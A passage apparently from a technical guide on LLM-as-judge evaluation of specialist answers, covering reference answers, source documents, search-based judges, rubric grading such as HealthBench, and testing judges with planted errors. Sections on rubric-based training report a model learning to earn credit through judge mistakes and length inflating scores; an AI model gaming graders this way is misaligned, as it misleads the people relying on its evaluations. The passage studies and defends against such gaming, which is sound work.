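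| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The fifth judge, Yi 1.5 34B, shows the same jump with a human reference. Without a reference, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance on questions it had got wrong. Those questions are probably harder in general, but difficulty alone can't explain the low kappa, because the human reference raised it to 0.81 on the same questions. It is less clear why GPT-4o did better there than on the questions it could answer (0.59). The other judges show no consistent pattern like this, and kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, so comparisons across a row are safer than between rows.

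Having a reference mattered more than the size of the judge. On both kinds of question, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed more closely with the experts when given a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

A developer might instead ask the judge to solve the question first and then compare answers, but this works only if the judge's solution is right. In pairwise comparison, using its own answer as the reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. A judge that wrongly works out a 24-month limit will fail an answer that correctly says 12 months.

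More recent work finds the same leniency outside English-language finance. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference reversed 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in the most extreme setting. On a sample that people had also graded, the reversals generally matched the human judgments.

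### Faulty references

A reference answer helps only if it is correct. MT-Bench comes with reference answers, written by GPT-4, for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked these references and found that 15 were faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, while others reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

To measure the damage, the researchers edited the human references to keep their style but reach a wrong conclusion. They also tried using references from unrelated questions, and GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct, as the reference. The comparison covers the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, and the kappas combine all five judges.

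| Reference | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed by experts | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one. It mainly caused judges to reject correct answers because they didn't match it. In a few cases, a judge noticed the mistake in the reference and still graded the answer correctly.

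Using the confirmed GPT-4o answers as references closed about two-thirds of the gap in kappa between judging with no reference and judging with a human-written one. On questions the judges themselves had got wrong, it closed more than four-fifths of the gap, with a kappa of 0.22 for no reference, 0.52 for the confirmed answers and 0.57 for the human references. So an expert can often check a model's answer instead of writing one. But GPT-4o answered only 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so experts would still have to correct or write references for the rest. The judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written them, and using their own answers as references made this worse. It is therefore better to take draft references from a model that is neither the judge nor one of the models under test.

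A reference can also be true but incomplete. When the speech researchers reviewed the cases where their judge and the hand grades disagreed, they found a reference that listed only one of the two properties named in the recording, and every answer that gave both had failed. A judge could fail the more complete answers about leases in the same way if its reference mentions short-term assets but not low-value ones.

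### Judges that ignore a correct reference

Even with a reference in the prompt, a judge may grade by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by taking questions from four general-knowledge and science datasets and replacing each reference answer with a wrong one. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. They wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and one to match the replacement. The judge had to decide whether the candidate agreed with the reference in the prompt, which needs no knowledge of the subject.

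The replacement was either a plausible alternative or a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. These are the results for random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
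| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

When judges failed, they often rejected a candidate answer that plainly matched the reference. Plausible replacement references caused smaller drops, with GPT-4o falling from 99.1% to 77.1%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, so the judges understood the task and could do it, but they departed from the reference when it contradicted what they had learned.

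A judge can't always tell a false reference from one that is newer than its training data, so resisting references that look false is risky, although in Krumdick's experiment it occasionally let a correct answer pass. If the standard-setters had raised the lease limit from 12 to 18 months last spring, a judge trained before the change could reject an expert's up-to-date reference and fail correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted less on facts that change quickly and more on stable ones, so a recent change to a long-standing rule may be the riskiest case.

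Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements on SciQ, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it helped with plausible replacements. Using a newer model seems to help much more than changing the prompt. The study describes the weakness as common to all its judges, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main results. A developer can check a judge by giving it a few references that reflect recent changes in the law or in clinical guidance, along with answers that match them.

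### Giving the judge the source

Many specialist questions have no reference answer, but they do have a statute, a guideline or a patient record that the answer must agree with. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much seeing such material helps a judge. Three judges of very different prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each decided whether 1,100 claims had support in a source document, both with and without the document in view.

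The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers a judge catches and the share of correct answers it passes. A judge that catches 60% of wrong answers and passes 95% of correct ones has a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775, and guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it made far less difference to balanced accuracy than showing any of the judges the document.

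Here, judges without the source document rejected 43% of the supported claims, compared with 15% when they could read it. A judge that has to look for errors without evidence can invent them, so missing information can raise the false rejection rate as well as the false acceptance rate.

A reference answer can't always take the place of the source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on news summaries, which can be good in many different ways, and on short questions with one correct answer. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracies:

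| What the judge could read | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the short questions, the reference was more useful than the source, partly because a correct answer repeats it. On the summaries, showing the judge a good human-written reference alongside the article removed most of the article's benefit. The share of correct sentences wrongly flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%, probably because each summary selects different facts, so a true sentence that is missing from the reference looks unsupported. The same could happen with a treatment plan or a legal memo, where two experts may make different but equally sound points.

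Each of these two comparisons covers only one judge and one dataset, though repeat runs gave nearly the same scores. For the summaries, a language model rather than a person matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. Only 32 of the 81 predictions tested in the study met the standard set in advance, so its measurements deserve more confidence than the theory behind them.

### How much of the source, and which parts

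The judge needs only a small part of the source document. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, it saw just the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint, which developers can easily do, reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

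Giving the judge the wrong document does much more harm than giving it too much text. A source that belonged to a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right source reduced them to 7.5. Hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only two to five percentage points. But a long source can still be of little help. On one set of long-document summaries, providing the source raised balanced accuracy by just 0.011.

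Even the right record can mislead if it has gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether the documents cited in an answer were still in force. They used internet standards, for which an official index lists what has replaced what. With a correct index, judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted 24 of the links:

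| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges seem to have treated a missing entry as proof that nothing had changed, even though the texts they were given suggested otherwise. Lawyers rely on similar records of amendments and repeals. A developer who gives such a record to an LLM judge should say in the prompt how complete it is and when it was last updated, though the experiment doesn't test whether such a warning is enough.

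### How much stronger models help

A stronger model knows more, so it can judge more answers unaided. Claude Opus 4.6 had no special source when it reached the high agreement on JudgeBench described in the section on overall scores. The problem shrinks as models improve, but it persists where the answer depends on data the model can't recall.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on that kind of question. Their 755 questions concern solar cells made with perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. Some ask for one figure from one paper, while others ask for a median or a trend across many papers. The researchers computed every correct answer from a database of 45,441 devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Besides the question and the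 system's answer, the judges saw the computed answer, the material the system had retrieved, or nothing more.

| Judge | What it could read | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
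| Qwen3 14B | Computed answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

The strong judge, Claude, was far better than the small one in every condition, but it still needed the computed answer to recognise wrong ones. Retrieved passages hardly helped it, because eight passages can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Even on questions about a single paper, it passed 30% of wrong answers with the passages, compared with 35% without them. A paper may report many devices, and an extract doesn't always show whether a figure belongs to the best one.

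The average score hid these errors. When Claude saw the retrieved material, it marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost the same as the true figure of 20.4%. But out of every 100 answers, it failed about seven correct ones and passed about seven wrong ones. When Qwen3 14B saw only the question and answer, it ranked a model answering from memory first among the systems, although that model was right only 4.2% of the time.

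The computed answer may have helped the judge partly because of the rules behind it. The judge also received the permitted margin of error, and some questions were ambiguous without further definitions, such as whether a record efficiency may include measurements under indoor light. A more precise question might have helped the judge even without the answer, though someone would still have to calculate medians and trends.

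A judge that sees the calculation catches more wrong answers but still passes too many. One of the six systems answered by querying the database. When Claude saw only this system's final answers, it passed 46.6% of the wrong ones. When it could also read the queries and their results, it spotted mistakes such as using a mean instead of a median, and passed 26.0%. When it had the computed answer, it passed 0.8%. The study didn't test a judge that writes and runs its own queries, so it doesn't show how much this would help.

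### Judges that search the web

When the facts are public, a judge can search for the evidence itself. The judge in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) works in rounds. It writes a search query, summarises the top three results, and notes whether they support or contradict the candidate answer and what is still missing. It then uses those notes to write a better query. After three rounds it rules the answer true or false.

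The researchers compared this judge, running on GPT-4o mini, with the majority verdict of three human graders on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The questions in AmbigQA are ambiguous, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts.

| Evidence available to the judge | Kappa, AmbigQA | Kappa, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One plain search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round with summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
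| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search brought the largest improvement, and further rounds added smaller gains. Each verdict took about 26 seconds instead of two and cost less than half a cent. The result depends on the search engine, since a different one reduced the three-round kappa on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70.

Search can supply facts the judge lacks, but it also adds a new source of error. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 verdicts on which the judge disagreed with the human graders. In 32 of them the judge had good evidence but reasoned badly from it, and in 15 the evidence was incomplete. The judge also has no way to weigh the credibility of its sources, so it could accept an outdated dose repeated on several websites over the one in the current guideline. All the questions were general. Much legal and medical information is behind paywalls or varies by country, so it would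 be unwise to expect a kappa of 0.91 in those fields.

Another option is to let the judge decline to answer. In a later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same three researchers measure uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible verdicts. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 99%, the verdict stands. If the probability is 60%, the judge searches the web and tries again, and if the result is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person to judge. The researchers set the two cut-offs using a sample of answers whose correctness is already known, so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a chosen share of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

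Confidence of this kind requires checking a fair number of answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted verdicts would be 0.95^n, which drops below 5% only at n = 59. A developer therefore needs at least 59 accepted verdicts without an error to rule out a higher rate, and more if any are wrong.

When up to 20% of verdicts could be wrong, search greatly increased the number the judge could give. On one set of everyday questions, Qwen3 8B accepted 82% of its verdicts with search, up from 7% without it. But one wrong verdict in five is far too many for medical answers. At a 5% limit, the judges could accept almost no verdicts on the two harder datasets, even with search. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

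The limit also applies to both kinds of mistake combined. Suppose 90 of 100 accepted answers are correct and 10 are wrong, and the judge makes five errors, all of them passing wrong answers. It meets the 5% limit but has a false acceptance rate of 50%. A developer worried mainly about dangerous answers should therefore set a separate limit for them.

### Choosing a reference, a source or an expert

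The choice depends on what would settle whether the answer is right:

| Type of question | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| It has one correct answer that an expert can confirm in advance | The expert-validated answer |
| Many answers are acceptable, but all must agree with a known document | The relevant passages, without a reference answer |
| It has one correct answer, but the candidate also adds explanations that could be wrong | The validated answer in one call and the passages in another |
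| It depends on a calculation over a body of data | An answer computed from the data, with the definitions and permitted margin |
| The sources conflict or have gaps, or the answer depends on professional judgement | Nothing yet: an expert should decide |

The third row uses separate calls as a precaution, because the reference interfered with the source when one judge saw both for the news summaries. None of these studies directly tests separating the calls. If an answer must include several specific facts, the developer can turn the validated answer into an itemised rubric.

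A judge may need no help on some questions, which the developer can check by having the judge model answer a sample of questions with expert-validated answers. If it gets many of them wrong, its verdicts on similar questions aren't trustworthy without a reference or a source. Even if it gets them right, the developer should have it grade the sample with and without the references and ask an expert to review every verdict that changes, because GPT-4o agreed with experts more when it had a human reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. Letting the judge search the web is a reasonable compromise for public facts where a mistake would do little harm, or for deciding which answers an expert should read first.

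Writing expert references for the 160 finance questions took roughly 160 hours, at about an hour per question, but the same references can be used to grade the next model without more expert time. If experts marked every answer instead, they would have to start again with each new model. The references do need a date and an owner, because if the standard changes a limit after the accountant has confirmed it, a judge using the old reference will mark correct answers wrong.

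## Grading against a list of required facts

When a question has a settled answer, an expert can list the facts a correct answer must state and the claims it must not make. The judge checks the candidate answer against each item separately, and a short program adds up the points. Fluency isn't on the list, so it should earn no points, provided the list covers the errors that matter and the judge reads each item correctly.

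### Writing the items and adding up the points

Each item in such a rubric pairs a concrete condition with a number of points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses positive points for content that an answer must include and negative points for content it must avoid. For the lease question, an accountant might begin with only positive items. The table shows the judge's verdicts on two invented answers, a short correct one and a long one that gives the limit as 24 months.

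| Item | Points | Short and correct | Long and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a limit of 12 months or less for short-term leases | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Says that leases of low-value assets also qualify | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says that the company records the payments as an expense over the lease term | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the treatment is optional | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives an example of a low-value asset | 2 | Not met | Met |
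| Total | 20 | 11 | 14 |

The standard formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, divides the points earned by the total of the positive points and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

> Score = points for all items met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

The short answer scores 11/20 (55%), and the long, wrong answer scores 14/20 (70%). The judge made no mistake. The long answer lost the six points for the limit but gained more than that from three easier items.

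The accountant then adds a negative item, "Gives a limit longer than 12 months", worth −8 points. The long answer falls to 6/20, or 30%, while the short one stays at 55%. Any penalty of more than three points would have put the short answer ahead.

Another solution is to score several items as one, so that an answer earns the points only if it meets all of them. If the first two items become a single item worth 11 points, the long answer gets 9/20, or 45%, and loses without any penalty. The accountant then doesn't need to predict which wrong limit an answer might give. Combined items work like the minimum thresholds for broad criteria, but apply to named facts.

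*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), uses a formula that also gives credit for each negative item an answer avoids. With the penalty included, the short answer scores (11 + 8)/28, or 68%, and the long one 14/28, or 50%. But a blank answer would score 8/28, or 29%, for avoiding the error. Readers therefore need to know the formula to interpret a rubric percentage.

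### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies this method to medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. TechRound counts 48,562 items, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. In one conversation, an emergency physician asks about new resuscitation guidelines, including how deep to press the chest and how often to give certain drugs. The list for grading the answer has ten items, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each one.

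To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts with 60,896 verdicts by physicians. The measure was macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of GPT-4.1's "met" verdicts that the physicians shared, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that GPT-4.1 also gave. F1 combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Like Cohen's kappa, it gives a low score to a judge that marks every item as met. The physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so such a judge would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to about 0.44.

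GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between GPT-4.1 and a physician, so by that standard GPT-4.1 did about as well as another doctor.

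However, the check doesn't cover most of the items that decide a HealthBench score. It used only 34 items, which the benchmark applies to many conversations. Most items are specific to one conversation, as were 85% of the 41,180 that *Does the Citation Matter?* took from HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas classify about 70% of the 34 shared items as normative, meaning they concern what a good response ought to do. GPT-4.1's agreement with doctors about whether an answer should have sent someone to hospital doesn't show how well it checks a drug interval.

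Other benchmarks have since adopted the method. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared its judge model with two groups of physicians on 82,500 item verdicts each and reports macro F1 of 0.844 and 0.808. These scores can't be compared directly with HealthBench's because the items differ too much. *ExecRubrics* (2026) names ProfBench and PRBench as benchmarks with expert-written, weighted items in other professional fields. OpenAI has also released a successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, for questions from clinicians.

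### Critical, supporting and trivial facts

Itemising can also make a judge too strict. A judge with a reference answer may fail a good answer for leaving out a detail that no user would care about. *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step* (Xie, Gwizdz and Feng, 2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects a correct answer to a developer's question about a software feature because the answer lacks the release date.

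Their prompt has the judge sort the facts in the reference answer into three groups. Critical facts directly address the question, and an answer without them is much weaker. Supporting facts add context but aren't strictly necessary. Trivial facts are optional, so the judge doesn't penalise an answer for omitting them. In the lease question, the 12-month limit would be a critical fact, the way the company records the payments would be a supporting fact, and the year IFRS 16 appeared would be a trivial one.

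Xie and colleagues tested this on 192 questions about the documentation of the software company Databricks. A customised version of GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt matched the human verdict on 85.9% of the answers. Five judges graded the same answers with the new prompt and matched the human verdict on 88.5% to 95.8%, so the best result was 19 more matching answers than with the ordinary prompt.

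The sorting may not account for all of the gain, because the study doesn't report how the same five judges did with the ordinary prompt. The study also covers only one dataset, which is about software. For specialist use, it is more worrying that the prompt lets answers add relevant facts that aren't in the reference, while its outline has no step for checking whether those facts are true, so an answer with every critical fact and one dangerous addition could pass.

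Sorting the items into groups also requires knowledge of the subject. Without information on why a 12-month limit matters, a judge may class it as supporting. It is safer for the expert to assign the groups when writing the items, and then convert the groups into points.

### Errors that no item covers

The main 2026 critique of HealthBench concerns mistakes that nobody thought to list in its grading criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 to medical questions and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included a wrong dose, a fabricated study and a missed contraindication. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

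The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own items and judge. They report a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs where the original scores higher plus half the share of ties. If the original scored higher in 30 of 100 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 60, the paired AUROC would be 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. Random scoring would give 0.5.

HealthBench reached 0.599. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, was close to 0.5, probably in part because it averages only 2.16 items per question, compared with 11.45 for the HealthBench sample. Ties were the most common result on both. On HealthBench, the original answer won most of its pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error.

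Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the scores reflected least, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these could change treatment. One of the study's examples of a threshold error changes a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, much like changing 12 months to 24. An expert can easily write an item for the number the answer should contain, but it is much harder to foresee every other number a model might add.

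Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 as judges instead of GPT-4.1, and ties were still the most common result. No one had verified the original answers, so they might already have contained errors, but this can't explain why adding another error so often left the score unchanged.

Specific items did help when they named the right fact. A separate test on short medical answers used long lists of items, 79% of which checked a particular fact. On the hardest pairs, these lists gave a paired AUROC of 0.792. Without the fact-checking items, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. This result overstates how well the lists work, because the items came from the same research abstracts as the correct answers. Even so, 73% of the fact-checking items were met by neither the correct nor the wrong answer. A very detailed list mostly penalises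 both answers for omissions, which again favours longer answers.

Experts can also add items for general kinds of error, such as "Cites evidence that does not exist". When Farrow and colleagues did this, the judge caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors. But it often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

### Longer answers and more points

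OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that length raises HealthBench scores because longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive items, and that a developer could use this to raise scores without making a model more useful. It therefore adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. On HealthBench Professional, the rate is 1.47 points. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,775 characters, so its score drops from 40.7 to 38.4.

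The length penalty removes some of the advantage of longer answers, but it applies equally to true and false text. A 3,000-character answer loses about six points whether its last 1,000 characters describe a real drug interaction or an invented one.

The problem became clearer when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, using its rubric scores as the reward. Even with a strong judge during training, frontier models preferred the trained model when they graded by the rubric and the original when they graded without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

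The content of the lists is a likely explanation. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Eat Your Precision* that 90.2% of the items in the same set of rubrics reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% for leaving something out. They also trained a model in the ordinary way and compared its medical answers with the original model's. GPT-5.4, judging overall quality without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When the training reward also required each sentence to be correct and necessary, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time, and they covered about as many rubric items as before.

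Language models made the comparisons in both studies, and the judges without a rubric may be biased. But those judges preferred the shorter answers, so a simple bias towards longer answers can't explain the results.

### How judges misread an item

Judges also make mistakes on individual items, even though a check such as whether an answer gives a limit of 12 months sounds easy. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge had newly given a model credit for an item during training and three stronger models all disagreed. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. The lease examples in this table are invented.

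| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving credit for part of an item | 36.0% | The item asks for short-term and low-value leases, and the answer mentions only short-term ones |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says that a nine-month lease qualifies, and the judge credits it with the 12-month limit |
| Accepting a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | The answer discusses a limit for short leases but never gives the figure |

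Fluent answers can benefit from all three mistakes. A grader can easily assume that a confident paragraph on the right topic contains the required fact. The model in training had learned to produce answers that earned credit through these mistakes, so the mistakes are probably rarer in ordinary grading.

Experts can prevent some grading errors by wording the items precisely. "States that the limit is 12 months or less" gives the judge a specific fact to look for, whereas "Explains the exemptions properly" leaves it to form a general impression. An item that joins two facts with "and" is better split into two. If the expert wants credit to depend on both facts, the program can award the points only when the judge has passed both items, so the judge still grades one fact at a time.

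The choice of judge matters as well. The table compares four judges with the majority verdict of the three stronger models on medical items:

| Judge | Same verdict | Credit not due | Credit wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

These are shares of all items, not the false acceptance and rejection rates used elsewhere. During training, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many undue credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same.

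Strong LLM judges can also be stricter than doctors. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a panel of physicians and three LLM judges graded the same answers on 1,797 items. The physicians' scores were about 7 points higher on average. The gap came mainly from positive items, where GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with the physicians was 0.768, compared with 0.920 on negative items. The physicians may have accepted wording that the judges rejected as too loose. A developer can't assume that a stricter judge is safer without knowing which side was right.

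### Checking every claim in the answer

A related method starts from the candidate answer instead of the expert's list. A model splits the answer into single claims and checks each one against a source or the results of a web search. Ryu and colleagues trace this to a 2023 measure by Min and colleagues, which reports the share of an answer's claims that a reliable source supports:

> Claim precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

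An itemised rubric mainly measures recall, the share of the required content that an answer contains. Claim checking can catch false additions that no expert foresaw, but not omissions. For example, the answer "Some leases qualify for a simplified treatment" would score 100% on claim checking because its only claim is true, though it hardly answers the question.

Farrow and colleagues tried claim checking on 380 pairs in which the original answer and the one with the planted error had the same rubric score, leaving out errors of omission. The checker listed the planted error among the answer's claims 88.7% of the time. It then found no support for 87.5% of these errors, so it caught about 78% overall. It did best on errors that are hard to list in advance, including fabricated evidence and wrong doses.

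However, it flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of the flagged claims may have been real errors, and in other cases it may have failed to find the right source. If most were false alarms, a rule that fails any answer with a flagged claim would reject about half of the correct ones.

Developers can combine the two measures, but an average won't necessarily put the correct answer first. Suppose the long lease answer makes ten claims and only the 24-month limit is false, while the short answer makes two true claims. With the rubric scores from before the accountant added the penalty, and F1 as the average, the results are:

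| Answer | Claim precision | Rubric score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 100% | 55% | 71% |
| Long and wrong | 90% | 70% | 79% |

The wrong answer still scores higher because the most important claim counts no more than any other. Ryu and colleagues' reward credits a sentence only if it is necessary as well as correct, but it also counts every sentence equally. In its own checks on medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI has a model with web access look for errors, then reports both the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers with at least one. The long answer fails on the second measure because it contains an error.

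For specialist answers, it makes sense to run both checks and keep the results separate. The rubric shows whether the critical facts are present in the answer, and the claim check shows whether anything else in it is false. An expert can then review the flagged claims, which takes much less time than reading every answer in full.

### Why a panel repeats the same mistakes

Taking the majority verdict of three judges on each item reduces errors if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

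Rao and Callison-Burch measured this overlap in their comparison of rubric judges. Besides the three LLM judges described earlier, they tested Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On a sample of chatbot replies from HealthBench, Jev's verdict differed from the physicians' on 92 items. The LLM judges made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items.

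Chance alone would have produced an overlap of 27.5%. The researchers estimated this from how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong verdict in other cases with the same item and physician label, which allows for a judge's general tendency to be too lenient or too strict on an item. The overlap was even larger for the 12 errors where Jev was most confident. The LLM judges repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected by chance. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of those 12, so disagreement among doctors can't explain those 11 errors.

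On the HealthBench items, Luna was right 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek 76.4% and Gemini 79.6%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right about 85% of the time. The actual majority was right about 77% of the time, roughly two points below Gemini alone, though that small difference may be due to chance. No panel clearly beat the best single judge in any of the study's conditions.

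Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the judges' errors overlap. The models may have learned from similar data, or they may all read an item literally where a physician would apply an unwritten convention. In the second case, a clearer item would help more than another judge. Developers often send an expert only the items on which the judges disagree, which would miss the errors they share. The expert also needs to see a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

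## Testing a judge with planted errors and changes of style

A planted error can reveal a mistake that all the judges make, which comparing them with one another won't, because the developer knows where the error is. Wu and Aji tested judges with faulty answers, and *Style Outweighs Substance* used altered ones, but a developer learns more by changing the facts in one copy of an answer and the style in another. An expert has to confirm only the original answers and the planted errors, not every grade.

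### Four versions of each answer

The developer starts with expert-validated answers and makes four versions of each. For the lease question, they might begin like this:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A lessee may elect a simplified treatment for leases with a term of 12 months or less. | You can use the simple method if the lease is 12 months or less. |
| Wrong | A lessee may elect a simplified treatment for leases with a term of 24 months or less. | You can use the simple method if the lease is 24 months or less. |

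The judge grades each version in its own call, with the same accuracy prompt it will use later. The developer then averages the scores for each version over all the questions and calculates two effects:

> Effect of correctness = average of the two correct versions − average of the two wrong versions
> Effect of polish = average of the two polished versions − average of the two plain versions

Here are invented results for three judges on a scale from 1 to 10:

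| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Correct, plain | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Wrong, polished | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Wrong, plain | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Effect of correctness | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Effect of polish | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Subtracting the effect of polish from the effect of correctness always gives the plain correct version's score minus the polished wrong version's score. For judge B this is 1.2 − 2.2 = −1.0, so it scores a polished wrong answer 1.0 higher than a plain correct one and should not be used to grade accuracy.

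Judge C should fail too, though its two effects are equal. It marks a plain answer down by 4.5 points for the error but a polished answer by only 0.5. Current models nearly always write polished answers, so the gap between the correct and incorrect polished versions matters most in practice. Good average scores can also hide individual failures. If the developer can tolerate a false acceptance rate of 5%, a judge that passes 12 of 100 polished wrong answers fails.

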